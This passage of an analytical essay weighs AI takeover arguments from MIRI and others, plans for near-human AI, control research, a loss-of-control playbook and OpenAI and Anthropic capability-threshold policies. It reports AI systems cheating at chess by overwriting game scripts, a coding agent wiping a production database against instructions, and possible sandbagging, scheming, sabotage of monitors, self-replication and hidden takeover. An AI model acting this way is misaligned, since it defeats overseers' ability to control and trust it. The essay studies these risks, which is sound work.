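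The real world also has no fixed rules. MIRI thinks this favours the stronger side, because people can't prepare for attacks they haven't imagined. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade Research told several chatbots to beat Stockfish at chess and gave them access to the computer running the game. Many of them cheated, either by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the game's scripts. This supports MIRI's view that a system trying to win may not keep to the rules. But the chatbots that cheated were weaker players than Stockfish, so a lack of rules can also help the weaker side. For example, people who couldn't outthink an AI might still be able to cut off its electricity.

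A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay argued that, with enough uncertainty, greater intelligence helps only on average over a long time and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. Even someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would find it hard to make a better forecast of the weather a year from now. On MIRI's argument, however, a superintelligence could prepare many routes to takeover and would need only one to work.

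How much that helps depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If ten independent attempts all go ahead, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If the AI instead makes them one at a time, and each failure has a 50% chance of leading people to shut it down, the chance falls to about 18%. MIRI's argument therefore depends on the AI being good at hiding as well as planning. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself undetectable or indispensable before it strikes.

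### How capable the AI would have to be

As in chess, it can be reasonable to predict a defeat without knowing how it will happen, but only when the stronger side's advantage is large enough. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon described an AI as far above us as we are above ants. The argument requires a much smaller advantage. The essay's minimum is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed.

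Yudkowsky and Soares explain where such a number could come from in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a computer would be at least ten thousand times faster. This is an estimate of what physics allows, and they don't offer it as a forecast of how fast any particular AI will think.

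An AI thinking ten thousand times faster than a human would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. The book, as quoted in Lawfare, compares a battle with superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military, which is a gap of about the same length. MIRI admits that technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, though it expects a fast thinker to find ways to need fewer of them. If experiments slowed the AI's progress a hundredfold, it would take about two years to get two centuries ahead. It would probably still win by then, provided nobody had stopped it and nobody else had comparable AI. But people would have much more opportunity to notice and respond in two years than in a week.

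An AI might not need to surpass humans at everything in order to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives examples of drawn positions that Stockfish wrongly judges to be winning, although it can beat any human. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough, and mention the Spanish conquistadors. (The conquistadors also had many local allies, and smallpox, so they are a less clear example than Stockfish.)

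The argument therefore requires only an AI that could defeat everything people could use against it at the time, including other AI systems, not one with unbounded capability. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses a similar standard in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he asks whether AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us, against the combined forces of the entire world. The better the world's defences are, the more capable an AI would have to be to meet this standard.

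An author who imagines a limited AI also has more to prove, because they must explain why each serious defence would fail. MIRI partly avoids this by arguing that people could anticipate a hundred different attacks and still have covered only a small fraction of those possible. That may be true, but if MIRI gives this answer to every proposed defence, it is in practice treating its limited AI as unlimited.

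### Why they call extinction the default outcome

MIRI denies that it is assuming the worst case. It says that extinction is the default outcome, the one it expects unless governments intervene, and its research leadership puts the probability at upward of 90%. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title of their book to what you would shout at a friend who was about to drink poison. The friend might survive, but you would expect them to die.

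*Are you just pessimistic?* argues that very few of the possible outcomes of superintelligence are good. It imagines a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is trying to bring it about. In its view, the same is true of a future in which a superintelligence is good for people, and it would be a mistake to weigh hopeful stories against frightening ones and settle on fifty-fifty.

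Nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, but many people are trying to produce AI that is good for us. Whether they can succeed depends on whether training works, so this comparison adds no support to MIRI's pessimism about training.

Reaching 90% also takes a lot of confidence. If extinction requires all four parts of the argument to be right, their probabilities must average about 97%, each given that the earlier parts are right (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.9). This calculation leaves out the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that his own estimate is above 50%. Someone who believed the 10% figure would be very worried but wouldn't call extinction the default.

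In the online discussion that followed the essay, one of its contributors gave a different reason for wanting a halt. They were deeply uncertain about the future, and confident only that we would lose if superintelligence arrived tomorrow. They favored a moratorium because it "solves the most problems in the most worlds", and said explicitly that they did not think we are in the worst possible one. This is a better argument for most readers, because they can accept it without being anywhere near 90%.

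### Why the argument leads to a halt

MIRI thinks that once someone has built a misaligned superintelligence, hardly anything people do will reduce the chance of extinction. In that respect the AI is like the Mossad in Mickens's column. Unlike the Mossad, though, a superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it, so the threat model can guide the decision whether to build one. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

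The ban has to be global because a cautious company that stops on its own leaves its rivals free to continue. The ban's proponents also don't want governments to replace the race with a single international project. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can.

MIRI's most immediate request is for an "off switch". Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance how to order a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out draft terms for a halt led by the United States and China.

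Yudkowsky and Soares think even fifty-fifty odds of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. That would surely be right if the response worked, but a ban that everyone ignored wouldn't reduce the danger. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that stopping is realistic once leaders understand the threat, and that treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent for checking compliance. Even someone who agrees with everything they say about AI could doubt this. Some people outside MIRI also support not building superintelligence. The blogger Zvi, for example, says in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed a public statement to that effect from the Future of Life Institute, but signing a statement is much easier than enforcing a ban.

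### How quickly AI passes human ability

MIRI's essay also weakened its case with other safety researchers by exaggerating. It claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that this seemed false for chess, Go and many other tasks.

Someone who defended the essay's basic point called the passage "decidedly hyperbolic" and gave rough dates. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took about eight years from 2009, and programs that recognize dogs in pictures took about five from 2012. A contributor who had helped edit the essay agreed with Greenblatt about the sentence. MIRI's own example, in which Go programs needed only a year, counts from a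 time when they still couldn't beat the worst professionals but had already been playing for years.

The defender suggested a more careful claim, that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually stop being able to compete within a few years. This still supports the view that human ability doesn't limit how capable AI can become, but it allows for a period of near-human AI. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks such a period would make takeover much less likely and give people more ways to prevent it.

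Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that the speed of AI progress doesn't affect the outcome. Their argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us, and the possibility of a sudden jump is a reason to act soon. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon that takes ten years to grow up. Its owners still face a first critical try when it becomes able to burn down their city. But the essay gives "little time to iterate" as a reason to expect failure, so more time must improve the odds at least somewhat.

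### Whether the argument discourages partial measures

People who doubt that anything will work against a superintelligence can still see value in modest precautions. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that kill switches in chips and protocols for shutting down data centres wouldn't solve the problem on their own, since there may be no warning, but they don't conclude that such measures are useless. MIRI recommends its off switch partly because it would help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet. The contributor who favoured a moratorium was also glad that other people were trying other approaches.

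The harder problem is how to divide limited effort. Suppose there is a probability p that MIRI's threat model is right and only a halt would help. A campaign would raise the chance of an effective halt by 5 percentage points. The same effort spent on partial measures would achieve nothing if MIRI is right, but would otherwise cut the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by 20 points. These numbers are invented. Ignoring any good that a halt would do if MIRI is wrong, the campaign is worth 0.05p and the partial measures are worth 0.2(1 − p), so the campaign is better only if p is above 0.8. (Counting that extra good could lower this to 0.75 at most.)

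Someone who gave MIRI's threat model a probability of 90% should therefore campaign for a halt, and someone at 50% should work on partial measures. But if the campaign could raise the chance of a halt by 30 points, campaigning would be the better choice for anyone above 40%. So people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can still choose differently because they disagree about how much a campaign could achieve politically. They can track chips and agree on who can order a shutdown without resolving this, since these steps would help to enforce a halt and also be useful in smaller emergencies.

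## The case for planning around intermediate capability

Many safety researchers who take superintelligence seriously still think most effort should go to the near-human AI systems they expect to come just before it. They argue that these systems will be able to do serious harm, that people will still be able to notice and correct the systems' failures, and that the systems will be able to do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

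Two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network, so the claim about harm needs little argument. The hopes about correction and research are in tension, because an AI good enough to do the hardest research may also be good enough to outwit the people checking it. Both hopes can hold only if there is a range of capability in which AI can do the research but can't yet defeat its users, and if AI stays in that range long enough to be useful.

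### Planning as if transformative AI were close

Holden Karnofsky came to this approach while trying to work out which grants and other actions would make advanced AI go better, but many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another. For example, slowing AI development is wise if the main danger is misaligned AI, but may be a mistake if the main danger is a reckless rival building advanced AI first.

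In 2022 he suggested answering such questions by assuming that transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) will arrive soon and come from methods like today's. He called this nearcasting, after the election "nowcasts" that estimate who would win if people voted today. Making a nowcast is easier than predicting the result of an election months away.

In Karnofsky's scenario, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its models on many kinds of task by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and nobody understands much about how the models work internally. Magma can delay a system for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Given these details, we can ask what Magma should do with the extra months, which is a much easier question than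 how to align a superintelligence.

Preparation also matters a lot in this scenario, because people will have little time to react if transformative AI does come soon. Anyone who repeats the exercise every few years can see how the answers change. Karnofsky doesn't think this is a good way to learn from experience, but there are few others in this subject.

He chose the assumption because it is useful, though he expects it to be wrong in an important respect. It implies that the world hardly changes until a year before transformative AI and then changes extremely fast, whereas he thinks the real transition will be less abrupt. This matters because the best actions may depend on how the transition happens. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* compares a path on which AI improves itself quietly, in a world much like ours, with one on which AI transforms the economy first. Nearcasting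 better suits the quiet path, where preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. On the other path, AI would already be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone built human-level systems, and governments might be struggling to keep up with industry.

### Choosing research for a two-year period

Buck Shlegeris used Magma to choose his own research, as he explained in a talk in 2023. He thought of his job as making one particular period of a year or two go well. At the start of it AI isn't yet very important, and by the end the economy is doubling every month or so and AI systems make decisions too quickly for him to help. (The length was a guess, he told the audience.)

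In Shlegeris's version, if Magma leaves its AI unused, somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe, and if it uses its own as fully as possible, that AI may take over. Magma wants its AI to do alignment research, fix security flaws in everyone's computers before a hostile AI can exploit them, and build the technology to enforce agreements about AI development. He therefore asks what technical research, done now, would improve the plan of a company in this position that was trying to be sensible.

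Some research, such as training AI to point out flaws in another AI's answers, passes because a company could use the result immediately. Other research passes because its results would hold whatever future systems are like. Shlegeris was most enthusiastic about deliberately producing small versions of the behaviour he feared. Researchers could then test remedies on something close to the real problem instead of relying on loose analogies, as they must now.

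He was least sure of the assumption that the company would be sensible. A careless company would ignore the research, and in that case he might do more good by trying to change how companies behave. He also doubted that this planning had helped him much. He thought his research over the previous year was perhaps twice as good as it would have been if he had hardly considered the future and had simply tried to do good science on neural networks.

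When he published the talk, he added a preface saying that he had sounded far too relaxed. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan within ten years, and called that totally unacceptable. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances, and that people should aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1%, for example by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. So someone can base research priorities on this scenario and still want the world to avoid it.

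### Using AI for the safety work

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes more generally how near-human AI might help. It identifies a "sweet spot" where AI can radically improve our ability to make systems safe, judge how dangerous they are and hold back their development, but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. The size of the sweet spot depends partly on those precautions, since better computer security, for instance, would let people safely use a more capable AI.

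In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith explains why AI help with safety research might be necessary. Figuring out how to build superintelligence safely could take an enormous amount of work, and people might have to do it fast. He is most scared of scenarios where AI does much of the work of improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Human safety researchers couldn't keep up. Carlsmith considers several alternatives to automating their work and thinks it unwise to count on any of them.

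Shlegeris imagined a task that would take a trillion person-years of work. By his count about six billion people have jobs, so it would take all of them more than 160 years. The trillion figure is only a guess, but if the task is anything like that size, people will either use AI for it or wait a very long time.

An AI that isn't vastly better than everyone at everything may have reason to cooperate, because its attempts to gain power could fail and failure could leave it worse off. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith compared it to an office worker who could embezzle money. The employer relies on security checks, laws and other people's disapproval as well as the worker's honesty. As the gap between AI and people grows, attempts to gain power become easier and these incentives weaken, until cooperation depends entirely on the AI's motives. This is a good reason to expect near-human systems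 to be more manageable than superintelligence, though it doesn't show that they will be manageable enough.

Carlsmith doubts that people will get to use the sweet spot for long, if at all. The AI might be worse at safety research than at other work, or might sabotage the research, and people might not be able to tell. He suggests the sweet spot as a natural place to slow down, which would give people longer to use it.

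Slowing down may be essential, because the AI that helps safety researchers will also help the people making AI more capable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts significant productivity gains for both groups and questions how far anyone can tell them apart. If AI made all research ten times faster, safety researchers would finish sooner, but so would their colleagues building superintelligence. Safety research gains on capability research only if it gets a larger share of the AI labour, or if its remaining tasks suit AI better.

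The sweet spot might also not exist as neatly as Carlsmith describes it. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* accepted a single scale of capability as a toy model, but was more doubtful about a range of safe capability, since an AI's safety depends on much else. For example, an AI could become very good at hacking while still mediocre at research, which would make it dangerous before it was much help.

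### What a few years of near-human AI would change

In the discussion under MIRI's essay, Shlegeris argued that several years of near-human AI would change the situation so much that any account of the danger should include them. It would be far more obvious, especially to people at AI companies, that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study near-human systems to find out when serious misalignment appears, and could give them jobs that nobody would trust to a superintelligence. These systems would pose their own dangers, but he thought people could probably control them.

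The defender who had called part of the essay hyperbolic asked whether a three-year period of this kind would change the conclusion. Shlegeris replied that it would make the likelihood of takeover much more complicated to analyse, and that after doing the analysis he thought takeover was about three times less likely.

He didn't show the analysis, so the figure is best read as a summary of his judgment. Someone could also accept the factor of three and still want a halt, because the remaining risk could be high. For illustration, a third of MIRI's 90% estimate is still a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Shlegeris's own overall estimate of takeover was about 35%.

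Part of his reasoning is that an AI has to do two things to take over: turn against people, and be able to beat them. He sees no strong reason why these should happen at about the same level of capability. Individual humans are clever enough to plot against others but generally can't overpower humanity. If AI starts plotting long before it could win, researchers can catch it, try out remedies and see which ones work. If it could win long before it would want to, people will have very capable AI that isn't working against them, and can use it to prepare for what comes next. The bad case is the one in which both happen close together, and that is more likely if progress is very fast. (Yudkowsky doubts that remedies found in the safe period would keep working afterwards, however slow the progress.)

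Another commenter rejected MIRI's view that doom is the default and estimated the odds of a hopeful scenario. They thought it about 60% likely that AI wouldn't scheme, or secretly work against its developers, until somewhat after it surpassed the top human experts at almost everything. They gave about 35% to a scenario in which AI doesn't scheme before then, people have a decent amount of time with such systems, and the systems successfully take over the alignment work. These numbers imply that even if AI doesn't scheme early, the rest of the scenario follows only about 58% of the time. After adding some less tidy routes to a good outcome, the commenter put the overall chance of one closer to 50%.

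### Losses of control that people could contain

Anyone planning for near-human AI also needs some idea of what a failure short of extinction would look like. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, grades losses of control by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It distinguishes three degrees:

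- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in the extinction of humanity.

Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This figure comes from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation.

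Grading loss of control by degree is useful because official definitions differ on whether it has happened yet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That arguably covers a recent case in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes this case. Without grades, one official could announce that loss of control had already happened while another dismissed it as speculation, each citing one of these definitions.

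For the playbook, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The others involve disasters such as pandemics, war and damage to critical infrastructure, and even the least costly comes to about $30 billion, so none is mild enough to count as a Deviation. The grading is crude, however, because it uses the same economic estimate for severity and persistence. A disaster that people could stop in a day would score as highly on persistence as an equally costly one that went on for years.

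The playbook's recommendations don't depend on the exact scores. Researchers understand little about which abilities and tendencies would lead an AI to escape control, so the playbook focuses on what people can already decide: where they use an AI, what it can reach, and what they authorize it to do. Before putting an AI into a power grid, for example, an operator could work out whether a failure would spread to other systems, and then grant only the permissions the job requires.

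These steps are possible today and should help most with Deviations and Bounded losses, where limiting an AI's access also limits the damage. They are a much weaker defence against a Strict loss. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate people into giving it more access.

Shlegeris aimed to get through about two years, while the playbook plans for a danger that doesn't end. It argues that society will very probably face a threat of losing control of AI sooner or later, as companies and governments give AI more access. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because a system with the right aims can still malfunction.

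### Whether anyone can foresee the period

The MIRI contributor who had helped edit the essay objected that people who want to make the most of the near-human period are "too confident in the shape of the window", because nobody can model the time between now and superintelligence with much confidence. They thought several hopes for that period had some chance of working, such as AI that helps us reason better, a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models, and slightly superhuman systems that solve alignment. But the contributor expected these hopes to fail together, and so didn't add up their chances.

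Whether these hopes are independent can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five and each has a 20% chance of saving us. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 67%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether people can tell good AI research from bad, it could be as low as 20%.

This is a good objection to optimism based on a long list of possibilities, but it also limits MIRI's confidence that people will waste the period, if nobody can foresee what it will be like. Shlegeris added that MIRI should describe the period even if doing so wouldn't change the recommendation. If you expected an invasion of America but didn't know which coast it would reach, he said, you shouldn't announce that it was coming to the East Coast. The contributor thought the situation was more like warning of an invasion and being asked why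 you hadn't acknowledged that a landing in the west would be moderately better.

Estimates of the period's length vary widely. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that less than two years will separate human-level AI from a superintelligence able to advance technology by a century in a year, and a 25% chance that the gap will be 50 years or more. Karnofsky has accepted that the period could last only months, though he thinks near-human AI could do a lot of work in that time. He also points out that AI research by AI might mostly increase the number of near-human systems rather than make each one more capable, and that this would be easier to handle.

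The period may also have no clear beginning. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts continuous, uneven improvement rather than separate steps, and suggests that people may recognize human-level AI only in retrospect, as they do recessions. There would then be no "buffer" between the first expert-level AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents where mistakes have serious consequences. That would be a problem for any company that plans to build an AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful agents.

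A plan that needs three calm years with near-human AI could therefore easily fail. Limiting an AI's permissions depends much less on how long the period lasts, since it does some good over six months or ten years. Handing alignment research over to AI depends more on the length, because the work takes time and people need time to check it.

### Research that looks right and isn't

John Wentworth thinks the greatest danger lies in the checking. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* he separates early transformative AI from the superintelligence that follows, and argues that deliberate scheming by the early systems accounts for only a small part of the total risk. Control research, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they try to, mainly addresses that part. In the failure he considers more likely, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence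 and gets an answer that looks sound but is wrong, though the AI need not intend any harm. Nobody notices the error, and the company builds a misaligned superintelligence.

A serious objection to the hope that near-human AI will do alignment research is that training on people's approval rewards work that looks right to them, and in alignment people often don't know what correct work looks like. A faulty method might go unnoticed until the first critical try.

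This argument is weaker against preventing early scheming. A scheming AI that wanted its successor to share its aims could deliberately produce this kind of flawed research, so part of the risk Wentworth assigns to superintelligence may begin with the early systems. One defender of control research, replying under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, thought Wentworth had described its main limitations reasonably well. But the defender was unconvinced that control should get less than, say, 20% of total safety research effort, because stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good".

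Even if Wentworth is right, people make the fatal mistake while AI is still near human ability, when they accept flawed alignment research. His argument is therefore a reason to spend less effort in that period on catching AI that means harm and more on telling good alignment research from bad. That may be very hard. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could pick out the safe proposals, because too few experts can recognize them and many other people have strong incentives to oversell their own. Anyone who agrees with MIRI should prefer halting AI development to generating proposals faster.

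Researchers could start measuring the difficulty now by planting errors in alignment papers and seeing how many reviewers find, much as Murray and colleagues tested their cybersecurity expert. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, that would be strong evidence for Wentworth's side. Finding most of them would be weaker evidence against him, because the researchers could plant only the kinds of error they already understood.

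## The case for acting on measurable capability thresholds

Any plan for the near-human period depends on guesses about how long it will last and what its AI systems will be like. The largest AI companies have tried to rely less on such guesses by stating in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require them.

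People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional promise. Suppose one engineer expects that AI will be able to shut down a power grid next year, and another thinks this is decades away. Both can accept a rule against releasing a model with this ability without strong safeguards, because the second engineer expects the rule not to block any releases for decades. A company that makes such a promise also has to say beforehand which results would change its behaviour, much as Popper wanted theorists to say which observations would refute their theories. But the promise is useful only if people can tell when a model has reached the threshold, and if the company is able and willing to keep it.

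### How OpenAI decides which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets thresholds for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It lists five criteria that a risk must meet to get its own category. Cyberattacks are a good test case because they meet all five, but not always in the obvious way.

A risk has to be *plausible*, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the AI to the harm. For example, a model could find an unknown flaw in the software that runs power stations, and an attacker could use it to shut them down. MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would win by moves nobody can foresee would fit this criterion poorly, although OpenAI partly addresses that worry by tracking AI that improves AI.

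For OpenAI to track a risk, it has to be measurable, meaning that tests of a model closely reflect its potential to cause the harm. For cyberattacks, testers can give a model real software and count the working attacks it produces. Nuclear weapons are much harder to test for. The expertise needed to build one is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk on its own, and it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of tracked risks in 2025.

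*Severe* means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on a national grid could cause that much harm. This threshold is so high that the least costly of the 12 loss-of-control disasters that Stix and colleagues priced, at about $30 billion, would meet it only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands.

The harm must also be *net new*, meaning that people could not already cause it without frontier AI, for instance with the tools of 2021. Hacking is decades old, but it can still qualify, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible for a new kind of attacker, or at a new scale or cost. For example, an attack would be net new if AI let a lone criminal do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2021.

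Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A blackout meets this criterion because its effects are immediate, even though engineers can restore the power. A harm that builds up slowly and that people could correct along the way does not meet it. This criterion is the closest to decision-relevance, because people have less reason to prepare for a harm they could easily repair later.

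Each tracked category has two thresholds. For cyberattacks they are roughly these:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Strong safeguards before release, and tight security around the model |
| Critical | Without human help, finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Strong safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what would be strong enough |

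The Critical threshold applies during development because a model that can break into well-protected systems could break into OpenAI's own.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, experts investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

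### Dangers that fail the test

OpenAI puts some of the risks that fail these criteria into "Research Categories", where it promises to develop better threat models and tests. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI survives, copies itself and acquires resources
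- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging the code that monitors it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Apart from the weapons, these are things an AI might do without or against human direction, and they are close to what Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Shlegeris fear most. Zvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

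OpenAI keeps a separate list because a company can't act on a threshold that nobody knows how to test for. It also attaches some duties to these categories. For instance, if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. But sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, is a problem for the whole system, because a low score on a cyber test is then no longer reassuring, however good the test is. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities, but either remedy helps only if someone first suspects the sandbagging.

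### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. It described the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) published a comprehensive rewrite, version 3, and a frank account of what had gone wrong.

Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was the main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still be unable to make one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials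 take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic called this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

In unclear cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. How much ambiguity matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that has crossed a threshold would cause £100 million of expected harm, and that either of two precautions would prevent it. A filter that costs £1 million is worth using if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%, while a pause that costs £50 million is worth it only above 50%. If test results can only place the probability somewhere between 10% and 80%, the filter is worth using, but it remains unclear whether the pause is.

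Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Ambiguity did much more damage to that goal, because a company can adopt a safeguard when it is unsure, but its uncertainty is a weak argument for restricting everyone else.

At the later levels, the problem was instead that Anthropic might be unable to keep its promises. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND considers a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

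Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that automates research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research into security and a searchable record of all its critical AI development work, but the company doesn't promise to meet that standard. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding public goals.

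The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Otherwise it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace. Under the formula for the value of an action, a pause that hardly changes the chance of harm is worth little, however dangerous the model. This argument is sound for one company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even though each might prefer that everyone did. The company making the argument also profits from accepting it. As a modest check, Version 3 requires both Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees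 the company to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also pointed out that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

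### A threshold that Anthropic kept redefining

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. In that version, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, as it had in April. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

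Doubling the speed here means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, by some measure, it would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) instead. Researchers would achieve far less than that just by working twice as productively, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

The earlier wording left unclear whether the threshold would be met if progress stayed steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown in everything else. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it would not, because the steady trend might continue. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

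Outside reviewers also had trouble judging whether a threshold had been crossed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

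Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are consistent, but they show that testing one model can no longer settle whether the threshold has been met. When a model crosses the threshold, the policy requires outside review of some reports and, in certain circumstances, delay. If the company can meet the threshold without any particular model doing so, it is unclear when those duties begin.

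On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants to slow it down. He presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he would like to see, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

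### How OpenAI responded to Astra

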